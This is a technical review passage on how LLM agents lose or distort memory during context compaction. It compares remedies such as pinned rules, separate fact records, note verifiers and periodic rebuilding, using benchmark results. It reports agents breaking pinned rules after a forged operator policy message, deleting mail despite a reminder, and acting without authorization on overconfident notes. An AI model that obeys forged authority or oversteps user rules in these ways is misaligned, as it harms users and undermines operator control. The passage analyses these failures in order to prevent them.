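*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a summary gets most things right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the files. The paper's method leaves visible gaps instead. When the context fills up, a program keeps the system prompt, the first user message and the latest turns whole. In the older turns, it cuts the agent's thoughts to 300 characters, drops tool results longer than 500 characters, and reduces each tool call to a short line with the tool's name and target. These lines show the agent which files it has read, so it can read them again. At the next compaction, the program discards the old shortened block instead of shortening it again.

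When compaction began at 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 this way and 55.5% with ordinary summaries. At 32,000 tokens the figures were 61.4% and 58.4%, a gap within the variation between runs. But this method loses everything except the first message after two compactions. The agent can reopen a file, but it can't recover an instruction the user gave mid-session unless the program also archives the conversation. Benchmarks that give the whole task at the start don't test for this.

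*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Agents solved as many problems when old tool outputs were replaced with placeholders as they did with model-written summaries, and the placeholders cost less. Shortening without rewriting can still lose users' rules, since the two methods in Wang and colleagues' test that wrote no summaries kept almost none of them. The paper's suggestion that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss therefore seems too strong. A program that shortens without rewriting still has to exempt the user's messages.

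Agents can also re-check information too often. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) describes data-analysis agents whose model rewrote their memory at every step. Some kept re-checking values that were still in memory. In one part of the study, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs made 100 or more calls, at eight times the cost, while no run without compaction made that many.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) offers a useful rule for what to keep when space is short: an agent can correct a stored answer only if its memory still holds the data needed to recompute it. Suppose an agent adds up invoices of $120, $80 and $50 and stores only the total, $250. If the user then says to leave out invoices under $100, the agent can't work out the new total, $120, from what it stored. By the same rule, it is much better to store "3 of 40 tickets" than "hasty".

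### Storing exact facts as separate records

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana store each fact in a small record that compaction doesn't change. Each record has a subject, a relation, a value and a source. If a team decides against the database Redis, the record is "caching technology, vetoed, Redis", with the meeting as its source. The program computes a key from the subject and relation. To answer a question, a small model identifies the subject and relation, the program uses the key to look up the matching record, and a larger model writes the answer.

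After the 2,000 drug measurements went through compaction, the agent answered all 20 test questions using the record store, compared with 8 using the summary. The perfect score was almost guaranteed because the store had not been compressed. It shows that the lookup works on clean questions, but when questions were phrased unusually, the lookup found the right record only 80% of the time.

The loss on the other side of the comparison is less certain than it looks. In the main test, which used a single random seed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 40% of questions after 37-fold compression. In a follow-up with several models, it answered none after only fivefold compression.

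Zahn and Chana's facts were synthetic, with exactly one value for each subject and relation. A real user may have two email addresses or veto two databases, so the program needs a way to decide whether a new value replaces the old one or joins it. Separate records can also lose the links between facts, as when Mem0 stored the budget app and its bank in unconnected entries, but they don't always. On 19 questions that required combining two facts, the record store got 15 right, compared with 6 when the model had all 500 facts in its context.

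A more basic limit is that a record has no effect until the agent or the program looks it up. The store still held the decision to retry failed requests 7 times, but an agent about to set the limit to 3 will see that record only if it or the program checks for a decision about retries. Separate records therefore suit facts that will be looked up, but rules need to be shown to the agent automatically.

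Records can include where a claim came from and how far to trust it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use, so the note carried more authority than its source. Labeling each note with its source's authority eliminated the unauthorized actions that had followed. Such a label could have helped in Kwon's test, where a tentative remark about Alice became a plain statement that she was an administrator.

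### Copying standing instructions unchanged

Chen's remedy for lost rules is constraint pinning. The program keeps the rules in a separate block, leaves that block out of compaction, and reinserts it word for word afterwards. It also checks that the new context contains the rules. The seven models broke a rule in 30% of episodes after ordinary compaction and in none with pinning. The pinned text took only about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become overcautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted actions, such as emailing someone inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

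Pinning failed most often against forged updates. Chen added a recent message, forged to look like an operator's policy change that superseded the pinned rules, and agents then broke those rules in 17% of 60 episodes. When Chen marked the rules as changeable only by the operator, the rate was 10%. The difference is about four episodes, so the marking may not have helped. Chen argues that a model can't reliably tell a real operator from an impostor when both appear as text in the same conversation, and that a full solution needs a trusted channel outside that conversation.

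Pinning also works only for rules that someone can quote. If a user keeps softening the agent's emails without saying why, there is no sentence to pin. Each of Chen's sessions began with one explicit rule, so the test provides little evidence about finding rules in ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues addressed that problem with a separate extractor, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) that reads each user message and adds any lasting rule to a list. The program attaches this list to the summary after compaction. The list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted rules, while the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12%, averaged over the compaction methods. Compliance rose from about 54%, which is little better than chance on a test with two possible answers, to between 93% and 96%.

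Asking the summarizing model to preserve such rules worked much less well. In the chats, retention stayed below 40% even with a request written specifically for this, compared with 90% for the extractor. Finding rules seems to be easier for a model that does nothing else. The extractor is also quick, taking 13 seconds or less for a history of 100,000 tokens.

The extractor reads only user messages, so it will miss rules in company documents that a tool loaded and promises the agent made. It also has to judge how long a remark should apply. The models in Liang and colleagues' test turned "you don't need to keep asking me" into a broad permission, and an extractor could make the same mistake. The error would then stay in the list, unchanged, through every later compaction.

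An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context, as happened in the 13 inbox sessions where the agent deleted mail after a reminder. For an action as serious as deleting mail, it would be safer for the program to refuse the delete call until the user confirms, whatever the agent remembers.

### Checking a note before storing it

A program can also have a model compare each new note with the history and reject any that the history doesn't support. Liu and Zhao tested this on 391 real notes, 78 of which were unsupported. In the most detailed version, the model received passages from the wider history and checked both the note's claims and the connections between them. It still accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes, depending on which model was used.

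Working out what would end up in memory shows how little this achieves:

| Verifier | Unsupported notes admitted, out of 78 | Valid notes rejected, out of 313 | Unsupported share of stored notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0 | 20% |
| Qwen | 60 | 29 | 17% |
| Gemma | 46 | 19 | 14% |
| Llama | 69 | 8 | 18% |

Showing the verifier more history mainly helped it accept good notes with incomplete citations. Gemma accepted 58% of these when shown only the cited passages and 96% when shown more history. But it also accepted more bad notes, 77% instead of 67%.

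The verifiers seem to accept invalid notes because the separate parts are true. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao gave them invalid notes along with passages that supported each part but not the connection between the parts. The verifiers accepted 65% to 88% of these notes, but at most 10% when the passages were irrelevant.

Adding more checks can make verifiers reject more valid notes. Liu and Zhao left the notes unchanged but asked the verifiers to confirm four more details, all known to be true. Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. If Gemma had judged each extra detail independently, it would have had to confirm each one only about 41% of the time to produce this drop. It seems more likely that a long list of checks changes how the model judges the whole note.

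*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes a program that splits the summary into entries at each compaction. A judge model then estimates whether each entry contains information from a tool's output or the previous summary, or only the summarizing model's own plans and interpretations. The program deletes the entries judged to contain only plans and interpretations and leaves the wording of the rest unchanged.

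Researchers first examined OpenClaw's summaries of tasks in a set of simulated apps. In these summaries, 67.7% of to-do items lacked a source, compared with 3.4% of entries for exact identifiers. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary changed this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the run failed on an action that followed a specific summary entry, and 22 of those entries had no support.

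Deleting such entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, across two benchmarks and two models. On the simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 78.6% of tasks in all three attempts with its full history and 64.3% with ordinary summaries, so even the largest gain would close only part of the gap.

Because the previous summary counts as a source, an error the judge misses once can count as supported from then on. The judge may also pass an entry that mixes a sourced fact with an invented connection. When the judge catches an error, the agent is left with an omission. This is often better than an error, since models could usually report that a note was missing.

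### Merging new material into a summary

Factory supports its claim that merging causes less drift than rewriting with a December 2025 test on more than 36,000 messages from real coding sessions. The company compressed the earlier part of each session, asked questions about the removed content, and had a model grade the answers from 0 to 5 without telling it which method produced them. Factory's method scored 3.70, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's 3.35.

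This is a vendor's test of its own product, and the three methods differ in more than merging. Factory removed 98.6% of the tokens and OpenAI 99.3%, so Factory's summaries were about twice as long. Anthropic removed 98.7%, so the 0.26 gap between Factory and Anthropic is the fairer comparison. An overall score also can't show whether the gap widens with repeated compaction, as the claim about drift predicts. All three methods did poorly at tracking which files had changed, scoring between 2.19 and 2.45.

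No independent test seems to change only whether the program merges or rewrites. The nearest evidence, from Zhu and colleagues' simulated conversations, is discouraging. With all four models, the system that folded older sessions into a summary lost at least as many early facts as the one that rewrote everything. The folding system may also have reworded old text, though, so this isn't a clean test of Factory's idea.

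*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's later compactions use a prompt that merges new turns into the previous summary. Min and Chen found about four unsupported decisions or to-do items in each OpenClaw summary, whether it was the first, the second or a later one. Only a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary, so the model was mostly writing new ones. Merging might protect old lines from rewording, if the program leaves them unchanged, but it doesn't stop the model from adding unsupported lines about recent events.

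### Rebuilding from the originals

A program that keeps the originals can periodically discard its working summary and write a new one from them. This limits how many rewrites separate a note from the event. In the earlier invented example, a business customer's record had an 80% chance of reading "private" after ten rewrites. Writing the record from the original each time would keep that chance at 37%, the error rate of a single rewrite.

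In March 2026, Lam and colleagues proposed the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework but reported no experiments. In SSGM, a program controls what the agent writes to and reads from its memory. It rejects new notes that contradict a set of protected core facts, and it filters what the agent reads by source, age and access rights. Raw observations go into a log that cannot be altered, and the program periodically corrects the working memory against that log.

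Regular corrections limit how far errors can accumulate. If each update adds at most ε of error, the total after *T* updates can reach *T* × ε. With a correction every *N* updates, it is at most *N* × ε plus any error the corrections leave behind. For ε = 0.01 and 50 updates, the limit is 0.5 without corrections, or 0.1 plus the leftover error with a correction every ten updates.

The bound assumes that a correction always brings the memory back to a small, fixed error, and this assumption needs testing. A model has to make the correction, and it may add unsupported claims of its own. Liu and Zhao found that such claims rarely contradict the history outright, so the gate would miss most of them. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the checks would slow the agent down, and that a strict gate might reject a legitimate change such as a user's new address. A long log also won't fit in one model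 call, so the program would have to rebuild the memory in pieces and combine them, which brings back some of the summarizing that rebuilding was meant to avoid.

### The case for forgetting

Keeping everything also costs money, mostly for reading the records rather than storing them. With 7,000 facts in the context, each question in Zahn and Chana's test cost $0.57, compared with $0.002 for looking up one record.

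Outdated facts can also mislead an agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which memory that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. An archive therefore needs a way to mark entries that are no longer true, even if it keeps them for the record.

Marking alone isn't enough to protect privacy. A raw archive contains everything users have said, including things a summary would have dropped, and Lam and colleagues warn that an agent serving several people could retrieve one person's records for another. If a user asks to delete something, the program must also remove it from every summary and note derived from it. Links from notes to their sources would make that much easier.

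Agents compact early to avoid context rot, according to *Slipstream* (2026), but it is less clear whether a shorter context improves their work. Kimi K2.6 did about as well on Terminal-Bench with compaction at 16,000 tokens (61.4%) as with its full history (59.2%). But GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of the simulated app tasks with its full history and 76.8% with summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly every fact in a prompt that filled 97.5% of its window. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, when histories were long, compaction helped agents that tended to stop early, but it lowered their scores by 8 points on short tasks. Clearing the window seems to help mainly when the history is long and much of it is stale.

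A program can clear the context window and still keep the originals on disk, except where privacy requires deletion. But if it forgets memories that haven't been used recently, it may lose instructions that still apply. SSGM gives each memory a weight of exp(−(*t*/η)^κ), where *t* is the time since the agent last retrieved it and η and κ set how fast the weight falls. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a memory last used 90 days ago has a weight of 0.05. A rule about deleting archives might easily go unused that long, so standing instructions need an exemption.

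### Which remedy fits which fault

The table covers omission, unsupported change, convergence toward the model's default account, and selective survival of some kinds of content. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that summaries overemphasize whatever recurs in the history, so repeated material, like emotional events, may survive more often. The last two columns are inferences from how each remedy works, because none of the tests above measured a remedy against convergence or selective survival.

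| Remedy | Omission | Unsupported change | Convergence | Selective survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievable originals | Strong, if the agent looks | Allows correction once someone doubts the note | Originals stay distinct | Dropped material stays available |
| Separate fact records | Strong for exact values | Protects correct and incorrect records alike | Should keep specific values distinct | Depends on what the model chose to record |
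| Pinned instructions | Strong for rules someone can quote | Keeps the wording, including any mistake in extraction | Protects only the pinned text | Rules no longer compete with other content |
| Checking before storage | No help, and may reject valid notes | Partial and uneven across models | Little help if the bland version is true | Little help |
| Merging | May protect old lines until the program trims them | Doesn't prevent new errors | May slow it, if old text stays unchanged | Little help |
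| Periodic rebuilding | Can restore lost details | Removes accumulated errors but can add new ones | Restarts the process with the same model | The same preferences apply again |
| Deliberate forgetting | Adds omissions | Can remove outdated claims | Little help | Depends on the rule for what to forget |
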